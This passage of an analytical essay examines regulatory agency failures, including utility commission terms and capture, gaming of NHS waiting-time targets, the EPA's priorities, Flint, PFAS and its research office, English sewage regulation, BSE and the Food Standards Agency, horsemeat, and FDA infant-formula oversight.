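Leaver tested the idea on the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices, using data on 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. When a utility's costs fall, the commission can make the tough decision to open a formal review to bring its prices down, or it can do nothing. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and those on short terms will need another job sooner, so they should worry more about their reputations and open fewer reviews. The usual theory of capture instead predicts fewer reviews when terms are long, because a company and a commissioner have more time to build a corrupt relationship.

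The results were evidence against capture. Moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the yearly chance of a review by about six percentage points on average. The increase was about twelve points for utilities whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most, as the squawk theory predicts. In five states that changed their terms during the period, mostly by shortening them, the share of utilities under review fell from 64% to 5%, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. The difference between the two declines is large but statistically weak.

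Longer terms were also associated with cheaper electricity. Leaver's 2007 working paper estimates the saving from an extra year at about $20 a year per household, but that is probably too high. The estimate assumes that an average household used 105 million BTU of electricity, or about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. That is roughly three times what American households used, and appears to be a figure for all their energy. At about 9,500 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be around $6.

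The records didn't consistently show whether the commission or the utility had asked for a review. Utilities normally ask in order to raise their prices, so the lower prices under longer terms make it unlikely that their requests explain the result. Experience could explain part of it, since commissioners on longer terms have more time to learn the job. Leaver replies that reviews dropped at once when states cut terms, before any experience could have been lost, but she accepts that settling the question would require data on individual commissioners.

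The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* objects that Leaver tested only a narrow kind of capture, in which companies trade favours for leniency. In practice, large companies have the most lawyers and the best access to the press, so the threat of a squawk may be one of the ways they capture a regulator. That seems right, and it makes the finding more useful, because rules against bribes and industry jobs won't protect an agency from a company that only has to threaten a press release. Leaver's suggestions include helping consumers to complain as well, and independent audits that publicise good decisions along with mistakes.

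### Targets and terror in English hospitals

England's health service was a large test of combining targets with blame. In the early 2000s the government set targets for waiting times, published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital, and let managers know they could lose their jobs over poor ratings. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called this "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

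The target worked on the official figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004.

But Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming, which means improving the figure while the service stays the same or gets worse. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times to just under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside because the four-hour clock started only when they came through the door.

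The worst case came from an eye hospital in Bristol, which had a target for how soon new patients got their first appointment but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. According to the hospital's own incident reports, 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. As in the 100-hour example, the hospital improved its figures by moving effort away from work that the target didn't count.

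Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the national improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures well enough. They thought some managers would never cheat and others would whenever they could, so a government that relies on targets needs to check for cheating.

### The case for counting anyway

Agencies should still publish numbers, because without them a failing agency could more easily hide its failure. Legislators can't sit in on an agency's work, so if it publishes no figures, they have to rely on its own account of itself or wait for a disaster. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage also depends on staff dividing their time as their managers ask, and somebody has to check that they do.

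There is also evidence that targets can produce real improvements. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), compared England with Scotland, which didn't punish managers in the same way. Long waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland, which presumably spared some patients months of pain.

The scandal at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, is evidence that performance measures can both distract managers from patient care and help outsiders detect failures. Public inquiries found that the hospital's managers had concentrated on finances and on meeting targets, such as those for waiting times, while patients suffered appalling neglect. But inspectors decided to investigate partly because the hospital's death rates were high.

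After the inquiry, an editorial in the London School of Economics magazine Risk & Regulation (2013) argued for using metrics as "a valuable resource for performance conversations" rather than as simple orders. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a minister who has just seen a bad number will want to do more than discuss it.

Agencies could also count more of the neglected work, even if only roughly. In the 100-hour example, a record of how staff spent their time would have shown searching fall from 50 hours to one. Hours are a poor measure of how well anyone searched, and staff under pressure could relabel routine work as search. But a manager who had to report the drop would also have to explain it.

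## What happened at environmental regulators?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened in December 1970 with more than 5,000 staff from other parts of the government, some of whom had been working against each other. It has since greatly reduced several kinds of pollution, but it has also neglected serious dangers and responded slowly to lead in a city's drinking water. England's Environment Agency has had similar trouble with sewage. Legislators and ministers caused much of what went wrong in both countries, so identifying the agencies' own failures takes some care.

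### Building a reputation through enforcement

William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, thought the new agency needed credibility most, and that taking on big polluters was the quickest way to get it. A week after starting, he told a meeting of mayors that the EPA was giving Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland 180 days to stop breaking water quality standards. *The Guardian* (Williams, 1993), an official history, reports that the agency referred 152 pollution cases for prosecution in its first year. In *Environmental Regulation* (1988), Ruckelshaus later remembered suing the three cities, but he had sent them warnings instead.

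The White House soon resisted this approach. In 1971 a judge ordered Armco Steel to stop releasing cyanides and other poisons into the Houston Ship Channel. The company's president complained to President Nixon, and a White House aide pressed the EPA to accept a delay because 300 workers would lose their jobs. While another aide listened, the EPA's enforcement chief telephoned his regional staff, who told him that Armco had planned those layoffs anyway. After a newspaper revealed that Armco had given money to Nixon's campaign, the company agreed to install treatment equipment on the EPA's terms.

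This fits Carpenter's theory of reputation well, since Ruckelshaus said openly that he was trying to impress an audience. But he may also have prosecuted big polluters because they were doing the most damage. He had used similar tactics as a state lawyer in Indiana, before he had an agency to protect. In 1970 both motives gave him reason to prosecute big polluters, so the early cases can't show which mattered more.

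The fast start left little time to reorganise the agency. Ruckelshaus had planned to replace the separate offices for air, water and other kinds of pollution with offices organised by function, such as research or enforcement. Williams explains that Ruckelshaus and his successors were too busy with enforcement to finish the job. The old divisions remained, and nobody in them had much reason to ask whether another office's problem was more serious.

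### What the staff thought was most dangerous

In 1986 the agency's head asked about 75 senior managers and experts to make that comparison. Their study, *Unfinished Business* (1987), divided the EPA's field into 31 problems and ranked them separately for cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to crops and buildings. The staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, ignoring the cost of reducing it and whether the EPA had the legal power to try.

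Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, describes how much guesswork this involved. He directed the office that published the study. For toxic air pollutants, the staff had good data on about 30 chemicals and little or none on hundreds or perhaps thousands of others. They had to decide whether the 30 were the worst of the group or only the ones somebody had happened to study. Even so, the participants were confident in the final rankings, which often differed from both public opinion and the agency's priorities:

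| Problem | Remaining risk, as staff judged it | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Pesticides | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Chemical accidents | Relatively high | High | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities followed public opinion more closely than estimated risk. Chemical accidents were an exception, since the public worried about them but the EPA did little. Congress's demands probably explain the agency's priorities better than public opinion alone. Congress had given the EPA nine major statutes, many with deadlines, and officials couldn't justify missing a deadline by saying they had been working on a greater risk.

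The most obvious defence of the EPA's priorities is that some risks were low because the agency had worked on them. Morgenstern accepted this for water pollution from factories and cities, which might have returned if the agency had cut its efforts. He rejected it for hazardous waste, where the risk looked low even without much past effort. Another defence is that voters are entitled to care more about a chemical dump imposed on their town than about the air in their own homes. That's reasonable, so a gap between spending and estimated risk isn't always a mistake.

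A second review, the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), came from a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers under the agency's Science Advisory Board. They called the EPA a "reactive" agency that carried out laws after a problem had alarmed the public, and wrote that it "has made very little effort to anticipate environmental problems". Their main recommendation was to direct effort where it could reduce risk the most.

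These studies mostly support the principal-agent account, because the staff were doing what Congress had told them to. But some of the fault was internal. Morgenstern observed that established programmes build up loyal staff and data that justifies spending more on them, while a new problem has neither. He also thought the agency should have been more assertive and asked Congress to change the laws. Congress never merged the laws into a single statute. LSU Law notes that campaigners later used the risk comparison in *Unfinished Business* to demand cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections.

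### Counting inspections

The agency didn't know much about its own results either. *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that 141 of the 146 measures in the EPA's management system for 1988 tracked what the agency or polluters did, such as the number of permits issued, rather than what happened to the environment. For instance, the water office wanted companies that inject waste underground to follow the rules, but it counted inspections of their wells, so an inspector could meet the target even if no company's behaviour improved.

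Puget Sound, in Washington State, was still polluted even though the EPA's clean-up programme did very well by these measures. The programme had issued every water pollution permit and was processing every waiver request. But when staff looked at the water itself, they found shellfish beds closing at an increasing rate, many fish with tumours, and contaminated sediment almost everywhere researchers looked.

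Counts of court cases and penalty totals are also hard to interpret. A fall in prosecutions could mean that companies are behaving better or that the agency has stopped looking for violations. A single case can also account for most of a year's penalties, as happened in 2016, when a court approved a $5.5 billion penalty against BP for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Inspections and permits are the kind of defensible metrics described in the last section. But the auditors also found evidence of a more innocent reason for using them, which is that the EPA had no good alternative. A river's condition depends on weather and the economy as well as regulation, and proper monitoring is expensive. The agency's operating budget was no higher in real terms in 1991 than in 1979, although Congress had given it many more duties. Officials said that monitoring lost out on funding because no law required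 it or set a deadline for it.

That excuse is fairly good for the 1970s but weaker for 1988, by which time the agency had known about the problem for over a decade. Its own air programme had measured pollutants directly and shown what was possible. The EPA estimated that by 1988 lead emissions were 3% of what they would have been without controls, which justifies an agency's budget far better than a count of its inspections.

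### Lead in Flint's water

In April 2014, managers appointed by the governor switched Flint, Michigan, from Detroit's water supply to the Flint River to save money. Flint didn't treat the river water with the additive Detroit used to protect pipes from corrosion, so lead from the pipes leached into the drinking water of a city of nearly 100,000 people.

Michigan's environment department enforced the federal drinking water rules under EPA supervision. The EPA's regional office heard about Flint's switch to a new water source in May 2014. By the time the agency issued an emergency order in January 2016, the office had received 87 complaints from residents and had sent form letters telling people to contact the state or the city. *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2018) found no record of a reply to 11 of the complaints.

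For the first year, the EPA's regional office could fairly say that the state had misled it about Flint's water. In February 2015, a test at one home found 104 parts of lead per billion, when the federal "action level" is 15. State officials told the EPA that Flint was treating its water to prevent corrosion, and admitted only in April that it wasn't. The regional office had much less excuse after that. One of its own scientists described the danger in an interim report in June, but the office and the state kept arguing about what the rule required. WTKR's *Watchdog says lack of EPA oversight helped cause ‘catastrophic’ Flint water crisis* (2018) reports the inspector general's conclusion that the EPA could have issued its order seven months earlier.

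The official test results made the delay easier to defend. The action level of 15 parts per billion applies to the 90th percentile of the homes tested, and Flint's figure was 6 in the first round and 11 in the second. Some of the state's staff wondered why the EPA thought one high reading was "such a big deal". But a city like Flint had to treat its water if its result was above 5, and both results were. Flint's testers had also flushed the taps before taking samples, which lowers the readings.

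Regional officials blamed the law, which didn't require the state to tell them when a city changed its water source. But they already knew about the change. They could have ordered Flint to treat its water, issued an emergency order, put conditions on Michigan's federal grant or warned residents, and they did none of these.

The inspector general's office attributes much of this to the region's wish to stay on good terms with the state. For years the region had let Michigan save money by not enforcing certain federal requirements. Michigan wasn't enforcing 10 of these in 2010, when a contractor advised it to reconsider, and 11 by 2015. This resembles Selznick's co-optation, since the EPA depended on the state to do the daily work and became reluctant to contradict it. The main alternative explanation is honest confusion about a badly written rule, and the EPA's water office acknowledged in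 November 2015 that people had interpreted it differently. But confusion about who had to treat the water wouldn't have stopped anyone from telling residents not to drink it, so the region's partnership with the state probably explains more.

### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals found in firefighting foam and in non-stick and waterproof products. They hardly break down, and researchers have linked some of them to cancer and other diseases. The manufacturer 3M told the EPA in 1998 that one of these chemicals was in the general population's blood. The agency set its first enforceable limits on PFAS in drinking water in 2024.

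The law accounts for much of those 26 years. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling tens of thousands of existing chemicals. Until Congress amended it in 2016, the EPA usually needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests to determine whether it was. To limit a new contaminant in drinking water, officials must also show that it is common enough to matter and that a limit would meaningfully reduce the risk. Companies made this harder by withholding evidence. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay more than $16 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, one of the best-known PFAS.

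But some of the delay was the agency's choice. It didn't order widespread testing of drinking water for PFAS until 2012. It had most of the results by 2016, but took until 2021 to formally decide to regulate even two of the chemicals. Morgenstern had described this trap in 1987, in which a new danger gets little attention because nobody has the data, and nobody collects the data because the danger gets little attention.

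Deference to industry is the best rival explanation. In 2006 the EPA asked eight companies to stop making and using PFOA and related chemicals by 2015, instead of ordering them to. The companies largely complied, probably sooner than a contested rule would have made them, so the agreement isn't good evidence of capture. A bigger problem was that companies switched to similar chemicals. Scientists from the EPA's research office and their university colleagues found one of them, GenX, in a North Carolina river that supplied drinking water, although no rule required anyone to look for it.

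### Closing the research office

The EPA no longer has an Office of Research and Development. In May 2025 Lee Zeldin, President Trump's EPA administrator, announced that the office's scientists would move to the offices that regulate air, water and other areas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025). In July the agency said it was eliminating the research office as part of a plan to cut its whole staff by 23% and save $748.8 million, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The office then had 1,540 positions, and up to 1,155 scientists could have lost their jobs, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *EPA’s research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off*.

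A smaller successor wouldn't necessarily be worse, and scientists who sit beside the people writing a rule may have more influence on it. But *Reducing Risk* had found that offices responsible for a single law tended to look only at the problems that law covered. A toxicologist who moves to the water office will probably study the contaminants that office already has to regulate, and is less likely to find a new contaminant like GenX.

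The closure was political redirection, not mission drift, because a presidential appointee announced it and gave reasons. The official reason was efficiency, and the savings are consistent with that. But the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that political appointees supervise the replacement office, an arrangement that saves no money. The tracker's February 2026 update reports that members of Congress had received official notice of the closure, and that it was still unclear what would happen to the programme that state regulators rely on for assessments of how harmful individual chemicals are.

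Other recent changes belong in the same category. In May 2025 Zeldin announced that the agency would keep its limits on the two best-known PFAS, but give water suppliers two more years to comply, and would drop its limits on several others, including GenX. In February 2026 the agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. In 1987 EPA staff had ranked global warming among the most serious ecological risks, so it is hard to argue that the agency lost sight of the problem by accident.

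The EPA had been through something like this before, when its operating budget fell by about 40% in real terms between 1979 and 1983, mostly under President Reagan. In *An Agency's Path to Independence*, Richardson (2022) argues that the agency withstood Reagan's attacks and credits Ruckelshaus with building it in a way that earned respect. If so, the early prosecutions were still protecting the EPA ten years later, though they didn't save its research office in 2025.

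### Sewage and star ratings in England

The Environment Agency regulates pollution from England's nine large water and sewerage companies, which have been private since 1989. Another body, Ofwat, controls their prices. Many English sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipe. When rain fills the pipe, an overflow releases the untreated mixture into a river or the sea so that it doesn't back up into homes. The law generally allows this only in exceptional circumstances, such as unusually heavy rain.

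The Agency has relied heavily on the companies for its information. Under operator self-monitoring, a company takes samples at its own sewage treatment works and sends the results to the regulator. This is cheap, but it depends on the company being honest. In 2019 Ofwat found that Southern Water staff had arranged for some treatment works to release no water when a sample was due, so that there was nothing to test.

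Each year the Agency also gives every company one to four stars, based on measures such as pollution incidents and compliance with permits. The number of overflow spills didn't count towards the stars, since a spill that a permit allows isn't normally a pollution incident. Severn Trent therefore earned four stars for 2023, when its overflows spilled about 60,000 times. That year was very wet, and the industry had only just finished fitting monitors to every overflow, so rain and better counting explain some of the increase in recorded spills. The ratings weren't always high. For 2024 the nine companies earned 19 of a possible 36 stars, the lowest total since the scheme began in 2011.

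A more basic problem was whether the permits themselves were lawful. The conservation charity WildFish complained to the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), a watchdog that checks whether public bodies in England obey environmental law. The law firm CMS explained that the watchdog was concerned that the Environment Agency, Ofwat and the environment department, Defra, might have misread the law and allowed spills too often. Ministers at first rejected this interpretation and said it concerned "points of law spanning over two decades", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Investigation highlights “possible failures” by Government to comply with environmental law*. In December 2024 the watchdog concluded that all three bodies had failed to comply with the law on overflows, according to its *OEP finds there have been failures to comply with environmental law*. It announced in July 2025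 that it would close the case because the three bodies had made significant progress, and it published its detailed reports that December.

If the watchdog was right, this was goal displacement. Officials checked companies against their permits, and a company could pass while spilling more often than the law was meant to allow. But the ministry made the same mistake, so the Environment Agency's habits can't be the whole explanation. The best alternative explanation is lack of money. The government cut the Agency's grant for environmental protection by more than half in the decade after 2010, and larger sewers would have meant higher water bills, which neither ministers nor Ofwat wanted. Lack of money explains the limited monitoring better than it explains the permits, since reading the law correctly costs very little.

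In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, published a review of the whole system of water regulation. Its *Summary Report* describes cuts in monitoring that left the authorities using old data to judge the state of rivers. The commission also heard that regulators were sometimes too risk-averse to use their discretion, which sounds like blame avoidance. It recommended a single water regulator for England, with strong restrictions on whom it hires and where its staff can go afterwards, to prevent capture.

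Accounts differ on what the Cunliffe Report recommended for self-monitoring. Addleshaw Goddard's *What is the Cunliffe Report?* says the report recommended ending the practice, while Burges Salmon, another law firm, describes a plan to strengthen it with more inspections, automation and outside checks. According to Mondaq's *Independent Water Commission Final Report*, the government said it would end self-monitoring and publish real-time monitoring data instead.

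Ministers also accepted the proposal for a single regulator and said they would abolish Ofwat. They promised a Water Reform Bill before the next election, and published a white paper in January 2026. Gill and Haile, in *Water reform*, warn that the commission's plan will be hard to carry out and that the new regulator will have to win back the trust of companies, investors and the public. Merging the regulators should make it harder for them to leave problems to one another. It won't by itself reveal pollutants that nobody is testing for, and the commissioners asked ministers to consider a legal mechanism to make sure somebody keeps looking for them.

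## What happened at food regulators?

In the 1980s, Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) was responsible for both helping farmers and making sure their products were safe to eat. When a new disease appeared in cattle, MAFF officials had to decide what to tell the public about a danger they couldn't measure. They chose to reassure people, and Parliament later gave food safety to a separate agency. The United States still has meat inspectors inside its agriculture department and leaves most other food to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the two countries offer a rough comparison.

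### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in November 1986. It destroys the brain, and it spread because manufacturers put the processed remains of cattle and other animals into cattle feed. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. A similar disease, scrapie, had infected British sheep for more than two centuries, apparently without harming anyone who ate them, which was encouraging but didn't prove that beef was safe.

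Officials knew early on that BSE might infect people. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes a senior MAFF official who told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk". The government gave the public a much simpler message. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is fatal and has killed 178 people in Britain.

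The public inquiry into BSE began in January 1998 under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. It had to judge the government's response by what people knew at the time, and its verdict was milder than many had expected. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government's measures were sensible but sometimes late and badly enforced. Ministers banned the suspect feed in 1988, and in 1989 they banned cattle brain, spinal cord and some other organs from human food. But they didn't tell the public, or the people enforcing these rules, that BSE might infect humans.

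Beef was only as safe as ministers said if slaughterhouse workers followed the rules, and the BSE Inquiry found that some official statements left out this condition. The omission undermined the controls, because workers who kept hearing that beef was safe had little reason to worry about a scrap of spinal cord on a carcass. When government vets made unannounced visits in 1995, they found faults at nearly half of the slaughterhouses.

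Phillips and his colleagues did not find that the government had lied. They concluded that MAFF had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and that most of those responsible up to March 1996 "emerge with credit". In their account, officials offered reassurance because they sincerely believed the risk was remote and were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction".

This is poor evidence for crude capture, but MAFF's responsibility for farming may still have mattered. Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'* recalls that civil servants knew from the start how easily Britain could lose its beef industry, and asks how culpable they would have been if they had caused its collapse in the 1980s. A false alarm would have ruined thousands of farmers, and everyone would have known the officials were to blame. Even without a policy of favouring farmers, officials who hear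 from them every week can find the comforting interpretation of weak evidence more persuasive.

The ministry also relied heavily on outside scientists, sometimes when officials could have decided faster themselves. In 1989, a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this judgement was wrong. Ministers quoted the reassurance far more often than the warning.

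### A separate agency

The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips inquiry reported, so it was a response to the scandal rather than to the inquiry's findings. Its main objective under the *Food Standards Act 1999* is to protect public health from risks in food and "otherwise to protect the interests of consumers". That objective does not require it to help farmers or food companies.

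Other parts of the Act deal with the failings that BSE exposed. The FSA may publish the advice it gives to ministers, so a minister can't keep an unwelcome warning private. When it decides how to use its powers, it must consider how uncertain the available information is. It must also collect information about food risks and follow developments in science, which gives its staff a reason to look for dangers before anyone complains. No minister directs it day to day, but it answers to Parliament through health ministers, and its board meets in public.

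Just Food reported the FSA's response to Phillips, in which its chairman, the zoologist John Krebs, promised that it would never withhold vital information about food risks. Krebs soon had to keep that promise, when scientists feared that BSE might have spread to sheep, where scrapie could mask it. The FSA told the public that there was a theoretical risk, but that it wasn't advising anyone to stop eating lamb. In 1990 ministers had given similar reassurance about beef without mentioning a risk.

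The rest of the government was slower to learn from the Phillips inquiry. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, who had served on the inquiry, complained that the officials in charge had overlooked its recommendations. According to Just Food, he feared that its 16-volume report would become a "£26m doorstop".

### Horsemeat

The FSA underwent political redirection in 2010, when a new coalition government took away some of its work. Nutrition policy went to the Department of Health, and in England policy on what food contains, and whether labels describe it honestly, went to the environment department, Defra. The FSA kept food safety and oversight of enforcement. Critics suspected that it lost the work because it had recently fought food companies over "traffic light" labels for fat, sugar and salt. Ministers presented the change as a tidier way to organise policy.

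Irish officials discovered the consequences of weak checks on what food contains. In late 2012, they had noticed that beef had become much more expensive but beef products had not, while the world price of horsemeat had fallen. They reasoned that somebody had a motive to replace beef with horsemeat. They tested some burgers and announced in January 2013 that several contained horse DNA. Horse made up about 29% of the meat in one burger from Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain.

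British authorities had last tested for horsemeat in 2003, according to the National Audit Office's *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* (2013). The auditors, who check public spending for Parliament, found that the 2010 changes had confused local inspectors and weakened intelligence sharing. For example, the Irish authority still dealt mainly with the FSA, although Defra now had the job of spotting this kind of fraud.

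However, the FSA was responsible for the whole subject from 2003 to 2010 and didn't repeat the tests then either. The split may have made the response clumsier, but it can't explain why nobody was looking. Wilson's theory of the core job explains this better, because staff regarded fraud as being at the edge of their mission. The auditors thought the systems for catching unsafe food were fairly mature and effective, but that the systems for catching food fraud weren't.

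An agency with limited money could reasonably have put salmonella ahead of horsemeat. Foodborne illness costs Britain about £1.84 billion a year, while the horsemeat made hardly anyone ill. The contamination also turned out to be fairly rare. By the end of August 2013, companies had tested 24,480 samples and found horse DNA in 47, or about 0.2%. A widely quoted figure of 1% is close to the rate in the first batch of results, from February, when 29 of 2,501 samples were positive.

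The motive for adulterating beef would have been easy to notice. The *Elliott Review into the Integrity and Assurance of Food Supply Networks* (Elliott, 2013) gives the example of a small, 10-tonne batch. Beef trimmings cost about £3.50 a kilogram, and animal by-products unfit for people cost about £1. A fraudster who replaces a tenth of the beef with by-products therefore saves about £2.50 on each of 1,000 kilograms, or £2,500 per batch. Irish regulators reasoned similarly from prices that anyone could look up.

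Local authorities, which did most of the testing, gave the auditors another reason for the gap. Some worried that national plans had directed testing towards known risks at the expense of gathering general intelligence. The authorities also had less money, and the number of official food samples tested in England had fallen by about a quarter since 2009–10. For 2013–14 the FSA reserved a modest 10% of its sampling budget for risks that nobody had yet identified, which was more useful than an instruction to stay alert.

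Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, led the government's review. He wanted the FSA to regain the programme that checks what food contains and to house a new unit that would investigate organised food crime. He found the agency "rather isolated and inward-looking", and was surprised that its chair had no regular meetings with the health and environment secretaries. He recommended such meetings but opposed bringing the agency under a minister, which he thought would compromise its independence.

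The UK government (2014) agreed to the crime unit, but Elliott's final report that September left the FSA's lost duties where they were. Food Manufacture's *Food Crime Unit still key to Prof Elliott’s horsemeat report* (2014) predicted that this would disappoint Which?, a consumer group that wanted the FSA to regain all of them. IFST's *National Audit Office publishes report ‘Ensuring food safety and standards’* describes the same division of duties at the time of a later audit.

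### What the British redesign fixed

The redesign of 2000 moved the people who assess food safety out of a ministry that also promoted farming, and let them publish advice that ministers dislike. The Food Standards Agency now issues an annual review of food standards with its Scottish counterpart and advises on whether trade deals would weaken protections for health. A minister would now find it much harder to hide a disease like BSE.

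The Food Standards Agency's (FSA) admirable founding purpose didn't give it control over the resources it depended on. Local authorities accounted for three-quarters of public spending on food protection in 2011–12, and they set their own budgets. Since 2008–09, 63% of them had cut their food enforcement staff, although the FSA's own monitoring found no effect on results by 2013. Companies also did a lot of testing, but they had no general duty to share results unless they found a safety problem. The agency could therefore be missing most of the information it needed.

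The statute also did not protect the scope of the FSA's work. In 2010 ministers moved staff and policy out of the agency without changing its legal objective. The Food Standards Agency (2025) still describes its job as ensuring that food "is safe and is what it says it is", although another department makes much of the policy on the second part. An AI institute could likewise keep a broad purpose in its charter after losing the staff who pursued it.

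### Infant formula in the United States

The Department of Agriculture and the FDA divide American food safety oversight in odd ways. Department of Agriculture meat inspectors regularly visit factories that make frozen pepperoni pizza, while FDA inspectors may visit a factory that makes frozen cheese pizza once every few years. The FDA oversees about 80% of the American food supply, including infant formula.

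In September 2021, FDA inspectors visited a large formula factory in Sturgis, Michigan, owned by the health company Abbott, and recorded some hygiene faults. That same week, Minnesota's health department told the agency about a baby who had fallen ill from *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that is rare but often deadly to infants, after drinking formula from the plant. In October, a former employee sent the FDA a 34-page complaint alleging that managers had falsified records and released formula without proper tests.

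Inspectors returned on 31 January 2022, 102 days after the date of the complaint, and found *Cronobacter* in the plant. Abbott recalled several products and stopped production in February. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner, later told Congress that copies of the complaint addressed to senior officials had gone astray in the mailroom. Frank Yiannas, who was responsible for food policy and response, has said he didn't learn of the complaint until February. The health department's inspector general (2024) found that the FDA had taken even longer, more than 15 months, to deal with another complaint about the plant, from February 2021.

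The agency had reports of four ill babies, two of whom died, but genetic tests didn't match bacteria from the factory to those in the available patient samples. Abbott denies that its formula caused the illnesses. Sturgis made perhaps a fifth of the country's formula, and a shortage followed the shutdown. By May, parents were driving from shop to shop while military aircraft brought in supplies from Europe.

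Self-protection probably doesn't explain much about the lost complaint, since a quick inspection would have been good for everyone's reputation. The pandemic and disorganisation explain more of it. Even diligent inspectors could not have made up for two gaps in the reporting rules. Most states didn't require doctors to report *Cronobacter* infections, so officials had no reliable count of them, and formula makers had no duty to warn the FDA of a coming shortage until Congress created one in December 2022.

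### Who was in charge?

Califf asked the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA, to examine how the agency managed food. The foundation's panel published the *Operational Evaluation of FDA's Human Foods Program* in December 2022. The panel found that three main offices shared the work. One wrote most of the rules, another handled policy and outbreaks, and a third ran inspections for the whole FDA, including its drug and medical device programmes. The panel also found that no one below the commissioner could settle disagreements between the offices.

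This arrangement led staff to seek agreement from every office before acting, and the panel described a culture of indecision and a reluctance to take risks. Food also competed for the commissioner's attention with medicines, where company fees and fixed review deadlines make delay much more conspicuous. So the FDA neglected some of its food work even though it had no duty to promote farming. Separating safety from promotion doesn't help much if safety then loses out to a more prestigious mission in the same agency.

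The FDA's inspection figures look very poor, partly because its target for foreign food plants was so high. A 2011 law required the agency to inspect at least 600 of these plants in the first year and double the number every year for five years, reaching 19,200. The GAO reported in January 2025 that the FDA had averaged 917 a year from 2018 to 2023, less than 5% of that target. The agency was also missing its targets for American plants, which require an inspection every three years for high-risk plants and every five for others. Officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of investigators. The FDA had 432 investigators for food in July 2024.

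Nobody could have met the foreign target with a workforce close to that size, so the shortfall is little evidence of how hard the staff were working. Inspections are also a weak measure of safety, as the EPA's well inspections showed. But the FDA can't judge a plant from paperwork alone, and the missed visits to high-risk American plants are harder to excuse.

In October 2024 the FDA combined most of its food work in a single Human Foods Program. It was led by Jim Jones, who had served on the Reagan-Udall panel and now gained more control over the food budget. The inspectors stayed in a separate office, so the reorganisation kept one of the splits that had caused trouble in 2021. Jones resigned in February 2025 in protest at the dismissal of 89 of the programme's staff, some of whom reviewed the safety of chemicals in food. In April the health department cut about 3,500 jobs across the agency.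 It said it was sparing inspectors, but they lost many of the people who arranged their travel and handled their paperwork.

President Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, also changed the programme's priorities, giving artificial dyes a higher place. The government asked companies to stop using six of them by the end of 2026. As with the EPA's research office, the government changed the priorities openly, and some of the new work may be worthwhile. The FDA had banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics because it caused cancer in rats, but went on allowing it in food for decades.

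The new programme faced a second formula scare in November 2025. Californian health officials, who supply the treatment for infant botulism, noticed that several of the babies they were treating had drunk the same brand, ByHeart. Investigators eventually counted about 50 suspected or confirmed cases. Federal rules required makers of powdered formula to test for *Cronobacter* and salmonella but not for the bacterium that causes botulism. The FDA acted within days this time, although some shops went on selling the recalled formula for weeks. The warning came from a small state programme whose staff saw nearly every patient, and the FDA had no equivalent.

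### Meat inspectors in a farming department

Like the old MAFF, the US Department of Agriculture both promotes farm products and inspects meat and poultry. Congress required federal meat inspection in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy slaughterhouses in Chicago. Inspectors checked every carcass for signs of disease by sight, touch and smell. This method suited the dangers of 1906, such as tuberculosis in cattle, but it cannot detect dangerous strains of *E. coli*.

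The department knew this for decades and held that cooks were responsible for killing bacteria in raw meat. In early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain sickened more than 700 people and killed four children, even though the meat had passed federal inspection.

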